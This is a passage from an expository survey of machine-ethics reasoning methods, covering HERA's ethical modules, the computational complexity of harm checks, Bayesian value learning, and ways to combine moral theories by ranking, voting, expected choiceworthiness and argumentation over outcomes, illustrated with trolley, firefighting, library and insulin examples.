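The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete, which means that a failure is easy to confirm once someone has found the right evidence. One shortened version of the plan that avoids the harm is enough. To confirm that a plan passes, the program may have to rule out every shortened version, and the number of combinations doubles with each added action. Lindner and colleagues prove that no efficient method works for every plan, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. They translate a known hard problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, into a do-no-harm check. Keeping an action stands for "true" and leaving it out stands for "false", so finding a shortened plan that avoids the harm solves the original problem.

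PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and researchers generally believe that they are harder. A program can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, but the time may grow exponentially. The utilitarian check is this hard because it contains the whole problem of planning. The paper proves this by giving the agent an easy plan worth 1 point and adding another point for solving an unrelated planning problem. The easy plan is permissible only if the other problem has no solution, so the module must determine whether that problem can be solved before it can judge the easy plan.

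These results describe the worst case, and Benninger's experiments give some idea of what happens in practice. They use the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares, and add a cat that the player can kill and a train that crashes if a crate is on the tracks. On one map, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution that killed the cat. The best solution that passed the do-no-harm test took 22 steps. Three of the five search methods tested found it in under a second, and the other two ran out of time after an hour.

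Benninger then added a train crash that the player couldn't prevent. The solution still had 22 steps, but two methods now took 12 to 15 minutes and the other three ran out of time. The program had to confirm that none of the 4,194,304 combinations of steps would have prevented the crash, whereas the final state had previously contained no harm to check. Rejecting a bad plan was usually quick, because comparing it with doing nothing was enough to show the harm.

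How a programmer writes the actions can also change the verdict. Benninger's planner used actions such as "move from this square to that one". If the program deletes one move, the player is on the wrong square, so later moves become impossible and the program skips them. It can then miss a shortened plan that would have prevented a crash, and so permit a plan it should forbid. Writing "move right" instead fixes this, but it increased the time to prepare one small puzzle from 0.07 seconds to 33 seconds.

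A robot that runs several modules together will therefore get their verdicts at different times. The deontological verdict is almost immediate, but only because the modeller has already labelled the bad actions. Double effect may need a long search, and the utilitarian verdict may not arrive before the robot has to act. The designer has to decide how the robot should treat a missing verdict, and treating it as permission would favour the theories that need the least computation. The robot can sometimes skip the double-effect search, because double effect forbids any plan that the deontological module forbids.

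*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler test for harm. A plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Checking this takes one pass through the plan. The test correctly forbids shooting the man in front of the trolley, but it would permit pulling the lever in the 2019 model, where the death is an effect of the trolley's movement, not the pull. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by listing the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, so the modeller has to work out the causal chain in advance.

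Their system can also produce permissible plans, not just check finished ones. For deontology, it removes every bad action before the planner starts. For do-no-harm, it marks each bad fact that an action produces and requires the plan to end without any marked harm. For utilitarianism, it has the planner look for a way to reach the best imaginable final state, then the next best, until it finds one that the agent can reach. If that state doesn't include the user's goal, the system reports that no permissible plan exists.

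### When the robot doesn't know what is good

All these tests assume that the robot knows the utilities. In the 2017 HERA paper, Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption for single choices. They give the robot several causal agency models instead of one, each with different utilities and a probability that expresses how strongly the robot believes it. They call this a doxastic causal agency model, from the Greek word for belief.

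Their example, the "cake or death" problem, comes from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can either bake a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. At first, it assigns equal probability to the four possibilities.

The robot learns by watching people praise or sanction things. Lindner and colleagues assume that the probability of observing praise for something is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't. For sanctions, the probability is 0.8 if the thing is bad and 0.2 if it isn't. After each observation, the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its belief in each model by the probability of that observation under the model and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

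Suppose the robot first sees someone praise a cake. The two models in which cakes are good each get 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the other two each get 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The four results add to 0.5, so rescaling doubles them to 0.40 and 0.10. The robot then sees someone sanction a death and repeats the procedure.

| Model | Utility of cake | Utility of three deaths | Belief at first | After praise for cake | After sanction for death |
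|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cake good | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only deaths good | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Each ethical module judges both actions in all four models. For each module and action, the robot adds up its belief in the models where the module permits the action. This total, the "belief in permissibility", measures how sure the robot is that the action is permissible under that module's principle. For example, the utilitarian module permits baking in the two models where deaths are bad. After both observations, the robot's belief that baking is permissible under the utilitarian principle is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80.

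| Module | Baking is permissible | Killing is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 → 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50 → 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75 → 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.60 → 0.36 |

The praise for the cake makes no difference to the utilitarian module. Three deaths matter more than a cake in every model, so the verdict depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarians find such praise less informative. But this prediction comes from the chosen numbers as much as from the theory. If a cake were worth 5 points either way, the praise alone would raise the utilitarian figure to 0.80, and the sanction would change nothing.

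The Pareto figures are high because that module often permits both options. If cakes and deaths are both bad, neither option dominates the other, so the module permits killing three people as well as baking. The same happens if both are good. So a 0.96 from the Pareto module doesn't mean stronger support for baking than a 0.80 from the utilitarian one.

The method also doesn't specify when the robot should act. After both observations, killing still has a 0.20 chance of being permissible under two of the modules, and the paper sets no threshold for how sure the robot must be. A belief in permissibility doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be, because it counts the models that permit an action without weighing what is at stake in them. Lindner and colleagues say their aim here is to keep the robot's beliefs about human values up to date, whereas Armstrong and others who used the example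 were interested in planning under uncertainty.

They hope that learning will reduce the work of building models by hand. The modeller no longer has to settle on one set of utilities, but still has to list all the candidates, and the robot can't learn a value that isn't on the list. The list grows quickly, since ten consequences that could each be good, bad or neutral give 59,049 combinations, even before considering how good or bad each one is. The robot also has to rely on what it observes. Each instance of praise multiplies the odds of "good" by four, so three people who praise something harmful multiply them by 64.

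The probabilities in this method apply only to values. The robot assigns a probability to deaths being bad, but not to utilitarianism or the Pareto principle being correct. The planner by Kolker and colleagues, by contrast, allows for uncertainty about theories as well as outcomes. Each HERA module produces its own figure, and the method has no rule for combining them. This causes no problem in the cake example, because all three modules favour the cake, but the robot would need another way to choose if they favoured different actions.

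## Settling disagreement by asking, ranking or voting

The simplest policy for a robot whose modules favour different actions is to report all the verdicts and let a person decide. The care robot that could lie to Mr Smith can do this because it has time to wait for a nurse's answer. In the trolley case, the five people would die before anyone replied, so asking would have the same result as doing nothing. A robot that asks for help therefore needs another rule for when no answer comes in time.

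### Requiring every permission, or only one

A robot could require permission from every module before it acts, or from at least one. The table applies both rules to the trolley case, using HERA's utilitarian and do-no-harm modules.

| | Throw the switch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian module | permissible | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm module | forbidden | permissible |
| Every module must permit | forbidden | forbidden |
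| Any module may permit | permissible | permissible |

If every module must approve an action, the bystander has no permissible option, because each of the two modules forbids what the other permits. Adding modules can remove permissible options but never add them. HERA's utilitarian, Pareto and double-effect modules all permit throwing the switch, so a robot with those three would throw it. Adding the do-no-harm module would leave the robot with no permissible option.

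A programmer could have the robot do nothing whenever the list is empty. But in the trolley case, doing nothing is the same as refraining, so the do-no-harm module would determine what the robot does.

If an action needs permission from only one module, both options are allowed and the robot gets no guidance. The system also permits whatever its most lenient module permits. The Paris version of Kant's rule permits an assassin to shoot someone, so the system would too, even if every other module forbade it.

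### Ranking the principles

A ranking settles in advance which theory matters more. In a lexicographic ranking, a lower-ranked theory counts only where no option is better under the higher-ranked ones. In the trolley problem, the bystander throws the switch if utilitarianism ranks above do-no-harm, and refrains if the order is reversed.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a software agent a ranked list of ethical principles for reconciling its beliefs, desires and moral rules. Their first example is a version of the dispute between Kant and Constant in which the murderer also threatens to kill the agent if it doesn't cooperate. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and it wants to avoid trouble with the murderer.

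| Principle, highest-ranked first | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | passes | fails | passes |
| Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | fails | fails | passes |
| Do anything possible that a moral rule or desire supports | passes | passes | passes |

Double effect rules out lying, the next principle rules out telling the truth, and the agent refuses to answer. This example doesn't really test the ranking, because refusing passes all three principles. Any other order would give the same result, as would a unanimity rule.

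The other example, about Robin Hood, is a better test. Robin Hood has eleven options, including giving money to Paul, stealing from Prince John and courting Marian. The top principle accepts only actions that are possible, desired and moral, and no option is all three. The second accepts only giving money to Paul, the one poor person, so Robin Hood does that. The third accepts courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter. If the second and third principles were swapped, Robin Hood would do one of those things instead.

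The agent can also use its principles to judge other agents. If it knows nothing about another agent, it works out what it would have done itself and disapproves of anything else. With more information, it can replace its own beliefs, moral rules or ranked principles with the other agent's. When Little John gives money to Peter, Robin Hood first judges this unethical, but he judges it ethical once he reasons from Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Their disagreement was only about who was poor, so ranking the theories or voting between them would not have resolved it.

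A ranking can also protect a principle from being outweighed. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient now but would then run out of power before reaching its charging station. If further emergencies are likely enough, a robot that maximises expected utility would leave the patient and recharge. Baum and colleagues think the robot should save the patient, partly because people wouldn't trust a robot that turned away. They therefore propose ranking explicit moral principles, with ties allowed, instead of adjusting the utilities until the robot behaves well. The drawback is that several later patients might die because the robot saved this one.

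Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes an equally rigid ranking of duties, in which killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying. To compare two plans, the program ignores the violations they share and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. It counts violations only if these are equally serious. In one test, an autonomous aircraft could turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft. It turned left, which seems right. But under the same rule, a plan with one theft is worse than a plan with a thousand lies.

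Some recent planners also use ranking. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023) compare plans by a prioritised set of values. Their agent can be optimistic or pessimistic about what other agents will do, or consider the responsibility it expects to bear. Kolker and colleagues rank whole theories and let stakeholders who are unsure which of two theories matters more rank them equally. Their planner then settles the tie by arguing from possible outcomes.

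### Changing the values with the context

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that each keep the same ethical reasoner in every context. When the context changes, the reasoner works with different values, goals and background facts, but the agent does not switch theories, for example from duties in daily life to utilitarianism in an emergency.

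The program Juno runs HERA in a repeating cycle. It observes its surroundings, determines which contexts apply, updates a default model accordingly, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible, and performs one of them. For example, having the lights off is worth +1 because it saves electricity, while poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night. Switching the lights off therefore scores 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening, so they stay on, but +1 at night, so they go off. Several contexts can apply at once, as long as they never give the same item different values.

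Juno also reduces the modelling work. HERA's Kantian module requires a list of each action's goals, which Dennis and colleagues found users had trouble providing. With Juno, users list goals for the whole system instead, and Juno assigns a goal to an action if the action causes it.

The Kantian module can only veto actions. On an ordinary evening it permits every action, so by itself it would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian module choose among the actions that the Kantian module permits, which in effect ranks the Kantian module above the utilitarian one.

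The combination makes a difference when the children are noisy and the system could quieten them by switching on a games console. The purely utilitarian agent switches it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent switches it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from that goal. If the parent just wants to watch television, switching it on would treat the children merely as a means, even at an hour when they are allowed to play.

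If the top-ranked module vetoes everything, Juno does nothing. HERA doesn't check this default, so inaction is the only choice Juno can make without permission.

### What formal verification proves

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, a technique that explores every possible run of a program, to test Juno under all combinations and sequences of contexts. They proved one safety property for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. If the property had failed, the checker would have returned a counterexample, which could show a user how a recent change to the values had made the house unsafe.

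The proof covers the agent's beliefs and its attempts to act, so the smoke detector could still fail or the evacuation could go wrong. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, and the proof does not show that the values in the model are good. The check is still useful because it would catch a fault like the one Dennis and Fisher found in their smart home, where double effect ruled out the evacuation.

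According to Dennis, researchers can also check that a system always picks the least bad option by its own theory, that it respects legal limits, or that it makes the correct choice in a particular scenario. One check on the aircraft varied the available landing sites and confirmed that it landed on a road only if no field was free.

### Votes and credences

The crudest voting method gives each module one vote. In the trolley case, HERA's utilitarian, Pareto and double-effect modules outvote do-no-harm by three to one, so the bystander throws the switch. But the result depends on which modules the programmer includes. If the programmer adds the Paris code of conduct, the Paris version of Kant's rule and HERA's stricter reading of that rule, throwing the switch loses by four votes to three.

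Giving each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, helps with this problem because variants of one theory can share its credence instead of each getting a full vote. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that the designer could set the credences or take them from a survey of the people concerned.

Ecoffet and Lehman also show that a poorly designed voting rule can bring the problem back. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, each theory has a voting budget equal to its credence, and a vote of strength v uses v² of that budget. Deontology can cast a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so the agent throws the switch. If deontology is divided into two variants that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, and the agent refrains. Ecoffet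 and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Another option is to consider how much is at stake according to each theory. The most influential rule of this kind, from the philosopher William MacAskill, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is a number representing how strongly a theory favours it. For each action, each theory's number is multiplied by the agent's credence in that theory, and the results are added up. The agent then picks the action with the highest total.

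The table uses Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for the trolley case with five people on the main track. The credences are chosen for illustration.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.4) | Deontology (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | −1 | −1 | −0.4 − 0.6 = −1 |
| Refrain | −5 | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

The agent throws the switch even though it has more credence in deontology, because the options differ by four points under utilitarianism and only one under deontology.

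This result depends on an arbitrary number. If the throw scored −10 under deontology instead of −1, refraining would still rank higher under that theory. But the throw's total would fall to −0.4 − 6 = −6.4, and the agent would refrain. When Ecoffet and Lehman made this change in their tests, it strongly affected what the agent did.

### Why the scores have no common scale

The utilitarian scores count the people harmed, while the deontological ones measure something like the extent to which the agent caused the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there may be no correct way to convert one kind of score into the other.

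HERA's yes-or-no modules make the problem worse, because "forbidden" isn't a number. In HERA's trolley model, throwing the switch has a utilitarian total of 4 and refraining has −4. Suppose an agent has equal credence in utilitarianism and do-no-harm, and the programmer turns "forbidden" into a penalty. The agent throws the switch if the penalty is below 8 and refrains if it is above 8. The do-no-harm module provides no basis for choosing a penalty of 7 over one of 9. An infinite penalty would suit an absolute ban, but then even the slightest credence in the ban would decide every choice it applied to.

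Finite numbers can have almost the same effect. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and the left-hand room has a 50% chance of containing four people. Utilitarianism favours the left-hand room because the robot would save two people there on average, while deontology requires it to help the person visibly in danger.

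| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, following a theory in which it has 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They prove that under this rule a theory can dominate, however small its credence, if its numbers are large enough.

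They propose two alternatives. The first, a trimmed mean, leaves out the most extreme scores at each end, up to a set share of the total credence. With a limit of 0.1, deontology drops out and the robot goes left. But if deontology had a credence of 0.11, it would stay in and the robot would go right again. The second, the weighted median score, prevents fanaticism entirely, but a theory with more than half the credence always wins, however much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues favour a compromise between these extremes.

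Neither alternative fixes the lack of a common scale, because Szabo and colleagues assume from the start that the theories' scores are comparable.

### Normalising the scores

For theories that rank actions without scoring them, MacAskill proposes the Borda count, which gives each action points based on how many alternatives rank below it. This turns every ranking into numbers, but it treats each step in a ranking as equally large, so the size of a theory's preference between two actions depends on how many alternatives the modeller happened to list between them.

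For theories that give each option a score, a leading proposal is to normalise the variance of the scores. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score from every score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten therefore doesn't change its normalised scores.

Ecoffet and Lehman's "double trolley" case shows the effect. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit the people on the main track. The next table assumes that there are five people on the main track, that the agent has equal credence in both theories, and that this is the only choice it will face.

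| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins as a compromise, although it is neither theory's first choice.

With only two options, normalising each choice separately would always give +1 to a theory's preferred option and −1 to the other, so the number of people on the track would make no difference. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it.

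A more serious objection is that adding an option neither theory recommends can change the result. Suppose the bystander at the switch could also trigger a disaster, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. This option widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one death and five nearly disappears. If the program normalises the scores over this choice alone, with five people on the main track, it chooses to throw the switch only when the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5 without the disaster option, or above about 0.89 with it.

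The program could first delete any option that every theory rejects. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this isn't a general solution, because a third theory that favours the disaster would bring the option back, even if its credence were tiny.

Szabo and colleagues object to normalising away large differences at all. Some moral claims are extreme, such as the absolute ban on torture in international law, and a method that rescales every theory to the same spread turns such a ban into one preference among others. The objection is reasonable, but it is in tension with their own worry about fanaticism, because unlikely theories can dominate if the designer keeps the large numbers.

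Ecoffet and Lehman also mention that a common scale may exist but be hard to find. Researchers could ask people for scores directly, or work them out from what people think an agent should do when it is unsure which theory is right.

### Voting budgets

Ecoffet and Lehman compare variance voting with a scheme that doesn't need the theories' scores to be comparable. They train a separate neural network for each theory to get the best results by that theory's standard. Each network has the same budget of votes to cast for or against the available actions, so using many votes now leaves fewer for later choices. The program multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent performs the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman call this Nash voting, after the game theorist John Nash, because the networks compete.

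They tested both schemes on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with between one and ten people on the main track.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number of people matter in the ordinary trolley case? | No, the theory with more credence always wins | Yes |
| Does the agent choose the compromise in the double trolley case? | No | Yes, if the credences are similar |
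| Does the unwanted disaster option change the choice? | No | Yes |

In a single trolley case, each network gains nothing by saving any of its budget, so it spends everything on its preferred action, however little is at stake. When the agent faced two trolley cases in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the networks saved some of their budget if the first case was minor. This made Nash voting partly sensitive to the number of people.

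Another test shows how voting can go wrong when a plan takes more than one step. The agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is bad, though not nearly as bad as the push. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push, which is best under neither theory. The program had estimated the utilitarian value of the lie as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology won that vote. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing the estimates on what the agent actually does next. The agent then stopped telling the pointless lie, except in a few cases caused by unstable training.

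Arrow's theorem makes some trade-off between the schemes unavoidable. It shows that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, always respects unanimous preferences, and never lets an extra, unchosen option change the result, one voter must be a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity but can let an extra, unchosen option change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting avoids this problem but can violate unanimity.

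Their experiments are too small to show how either scheme would work in a real robot. They used only two main theories, with hand-written scores, and trained each variant once. Nash voting was also often unstable, and for unstable runs they chose the plot that seemed to them most representative.

They reject choosing a theory at random in proportion to its credence. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 recommended shutting down the internet forever, an agent that drew a theory at random for every action would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand actions.

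### Credences that depend on the action

The newest proposal, in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), changes the credences themselves. In its example, the firefighting robot is in a hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people later, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on predicting that the blockade will continue, and a small robot has too little computing power to predict this reliably. The program therefore lowers the robot's credence in utilitarianism for the left room only, multiplying the original 0.6 by a reliability factor of 0.1 and rescaling the result to about 0.13.

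Szabo and Modgil show that such adjustments can make the robot reject an option that is better under every theory. In their example, the robot is unsure between act utilitarianism and a "two-level" version that uses rules where they exist and calculation elsewhere. The left room is better under both theories. The two-level theory has a reliable rule for the right room, so the robot raises its credence in that theory when it evaluates that room. For the left room, both theories rely on the same poor calculation, so their credences stay the same.

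| | Act utilitarian score × credence | Two-level score × credence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 × 0.6 | 4 × 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 × 0.13 | 3 × 0.87 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found within them. They compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments. Women's overall rate was lower because they more often applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

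The comparison seems to count against them. At Berkeley, the overall figure misrepresented how the departments treated women, and the departmental figures were the ones to trust. By analogy, the robot should trust the theories' separate verdicts and go left.

The reversal also depends on where the two-level theory's scale starts. If all its scores were 3 points lower, the left room would score 1 and the right room 0, so the left room would still lead by the same margin. But the totals would then be 1 and 0, and the robot would go left. With ordinary expected choiceworthiness, such a shift never changes the choice, because each theory has the same credence for every action.

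Szabo and Modgil still have a good reason to look beyond fixed credences. They criticise research on moral uncertainty for treating theories as mere utility functions or preference orders, which leaves out how and why a theory reaches its evaluations. HERA's modules keep some of this information, because they can report which condition an action failed, but a vote or weighted sum uses only the verdict or score.

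## Settling disagreement by arguing from possible outcomes

The program by Kolker and colleagues compares actions outcome by outcome, instead of taking a vote or adding up scores for each action as a whole. A bad outcome counts against an action only if another action could have turned out better and the agent had reason to expect this.

### Hansson's hypothetical retrospection

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, looks for a way to make decisions that can still be defended after something has gone wrong. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability. Hansson points out that companies seldom defend themselves after an accident by saying their policy had the best expected results. They usually admit they should have done more, or blame someone else.

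Hansson's procedure is to choose an action that you could defend whatever the outcome, given what you knew when you chose it. Nobody can check every possible future, so Hansson suggests looking for the ones in which each action would be hardest to defend.

This differs from avoiding regret, which can depend on information that nobody had at the time. In one of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm that never goes off. The decision was still right, because there could have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not having bought sprinklers as well, but not buying them may also have been right if a fire was unlikely and the money was needed elsewhere. Someone defending a decision after one outcome can therefore point to the other outcomes that were possible.

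Kolker and colleagues introduce the procedure with another example from Hansson. You can take an apple or toss a coin that wins you a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If you toss and lose, you can still defend your choice, because you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. You couldn't defend taking the apple and passing up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

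Sometimes no action is defensible in every outcome. Hansson then recommends the action whose least defensible outcome is easiest to defend, while Kolker and colleagues choose the action with the highest total probability of defensible outcomes. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of an inexcusable disaster and another has a 10% chance of an inexcusable but minor broken promise. Kolker and colleagues' rule favors the first action, because it has a 99% chance of a defensible outcome. Hansson's rule favors the second if the disaster is harder to defend than the broken promise.

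One objection is that imagining the future adds nothing, since the agent's knowledge and values stay the same. Hansson replies that imagining hindsight makes people think more concretely and seriously. This may be true of people, but a program doesn't take some decisions more seriously than others. Kolker and colleagues give a different reason for using the procedure in machines, which is that it both selects an action and produces a justification for it.

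### How the program builds and attacks arguments

The program takes a list of actions, the possible outcomes of each action, and the probability of each outcome. The user can enter a probability as a number or in words, such as "almost certain", which stands for 93%, plus or minus 6 percentage points.

For each outcome, the program creates one argument, which claims that the action was acceptable even though it led to that outcome. It then compares every pair of arguments for different actions. Under a given theory, the argument from outcome 1 of action A attacks the argument from outcome 2 of action B if the answer to both of these "critical questions" is yes:

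1. Did outcome 2 violate the theory when outcome 1 did not?
2. Was action B more likely than action A to violate it?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether outcome 2 had less utility than outcome 1 and whether action B had less expected utility than action A. (The paper's text has these questions the wrong way round, but its pseudocode has them right.) The second question keeps an agent from being blamed for a good decision that turned out badly through bad luck.

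An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that no argument attacks. The program selects the action with the highest acceptability.

In the apple case, the holiday outcome attacks the apple, because the holiday is better and only the coin offers a chance of it. The apple can't attack the losing toss, because the second question rules out that attack. The coin therefore has an acceptability of 1 and the apple has 0.

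The apple and the holiday belong to different "utility classes". Any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one, so the modeller doesn't have to decide how many apples a holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong, because the program would give up a lifetime of free apples for a minute chance of the holiday.

Without these classes or a second theory, a utilitarian who uses the program will always make the same choice as one who maximises expected utility. If one action has the highest expected utility, the second question protects all its outcomes. Every other action has at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, so it loses some acceptability.

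### The library example

Kolker and colleagues test the program on an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test. The library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book, so the book is probably useful. The library can recommend it, which would use the other students' data without their consent, or it can ignore the data.

If the library recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student reads it. The student passes with probability 0.7 after reading it and 0.3 otherwise. A recommendation therefore raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. Recommending has eight possible outcomes and ignoring has two, so the program creates ten arguments.

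The first three tests use only utilitarianism, with a pass worth 1 point.

| Value of others finding out | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

In the first two tests, the only argument attacked is the one from the outcome in which the library ignores the book and the student fails. In the third, the attacks are reversed. The choice changes when others finding out is 4.8 times as bad as passing is good. At that point, the expected harm, 0.05 times the harm of others finding out, equals the expected benefit of raising the chance of passing by 0.24.

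In a fourth test, the harm of others finding out is in a higher utility class than passing. The library ignores the book, and would even if the chance of discovery were one in a million.

The last test uses the first set of values again and adds a duty-based theory that forbids misusing data. Every outcome of recommending breaks this rule and no outcome of ignoring does, so all eight arguments for recommending are attacked and its acceptability is 0. Utilitarianism still supports an attack on the outcome in which the library ignores the book and the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. This leaves ignoring with an acceptability of 0.3, which makes it the preferred action.

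The paper gives the probability of that failure as 0.3 in one place and 0.7 in another. The decision tree has 0.7, which must be right because the student passes unaided with probability 0.3. The slip doesn't affect the choice, since ignoring would win with either number. Another problem is that the printed pseudocode records neither attack when the two theories support attacks in opposite directions between the same pair of arguments. It would therefore give ignoring an acceptability of 1.0 and hide the library's dilemma.

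The critical questions depend only on which result is better under a given theory, so nobody has to convert breaches of data protection into points. This avoids a problem with weighted sums of the theories' scores, which lack a common scale. The drawback is that the method does not account for the size of the stakes. If passing were worth a million points instead of one, the library would still ignore the book, by 0.3 to 0.

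### Extending the method to sequences of actions

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method to plans with uncertain results, which the plan-level principles in HERA can't handle. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model made up of states, actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state at each time step.

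An ordinary Markov decision process scores each step with a single reward. The multi-moral version replaces the reward with several "moral considerations", which can take different forms. For utilitarianism, the consideration is a number, and the program calculates its expected value. For an absolute ban on stealing, the consideration is true or false, and a policy with any chance of theft violates the ban.

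The program now creates an argument for each possible history, a full sequence of states and actions up to a time limit. The critical questions compare histories and policies in the same way they compared outcomes and actions.

If the designer has ranked the theories, an attack fails when a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack over the attacker's policy. Theories of equal rank cannot block each other's attacks, and the program handles their disagreement by adding up the attacks:

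- non-acceptability of a policy = the sum, over all its histories, of (probability of the history × number of attacks on it)

The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If the figure is 0, no attack on the policy succeeds.

### The lost insulin

The test case is a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it.

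Kolker and colleagues first present a small version in which new insulin arrives after two hours. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour of waiting, and each death has a utility of −10. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of −8.4. Stealing has an expected utility of −5, so utilitarianism favours it. A second theory of equal rank forbids stealing absolutely.

| Policy | What happens | Probability | Attack under utilitarianism | Attack under the ban |
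|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | no | no |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | yes | no |
| Steal | both live | 0.60 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Hal dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Carla dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | both die | 0.10 | no | yes |

Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so Hal should wait. Waiting leads to 0.84 deaths on average, compared with 0.5 for stealing. Stealing still scores worse because it is certain to break a rule, while waiting leaves Hal a small chance of surviving. Hal should wait even if that chance were one in a thousand.

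These figures count each theory at most once per history, although the formula as written counts every attacking argument. Under the literal formula, stealing would score 3.0, because waiting has three histories (Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second, or lives) and each attacks every argument for stealing. The score would then depend on how many histories the modeller divides waiting into.

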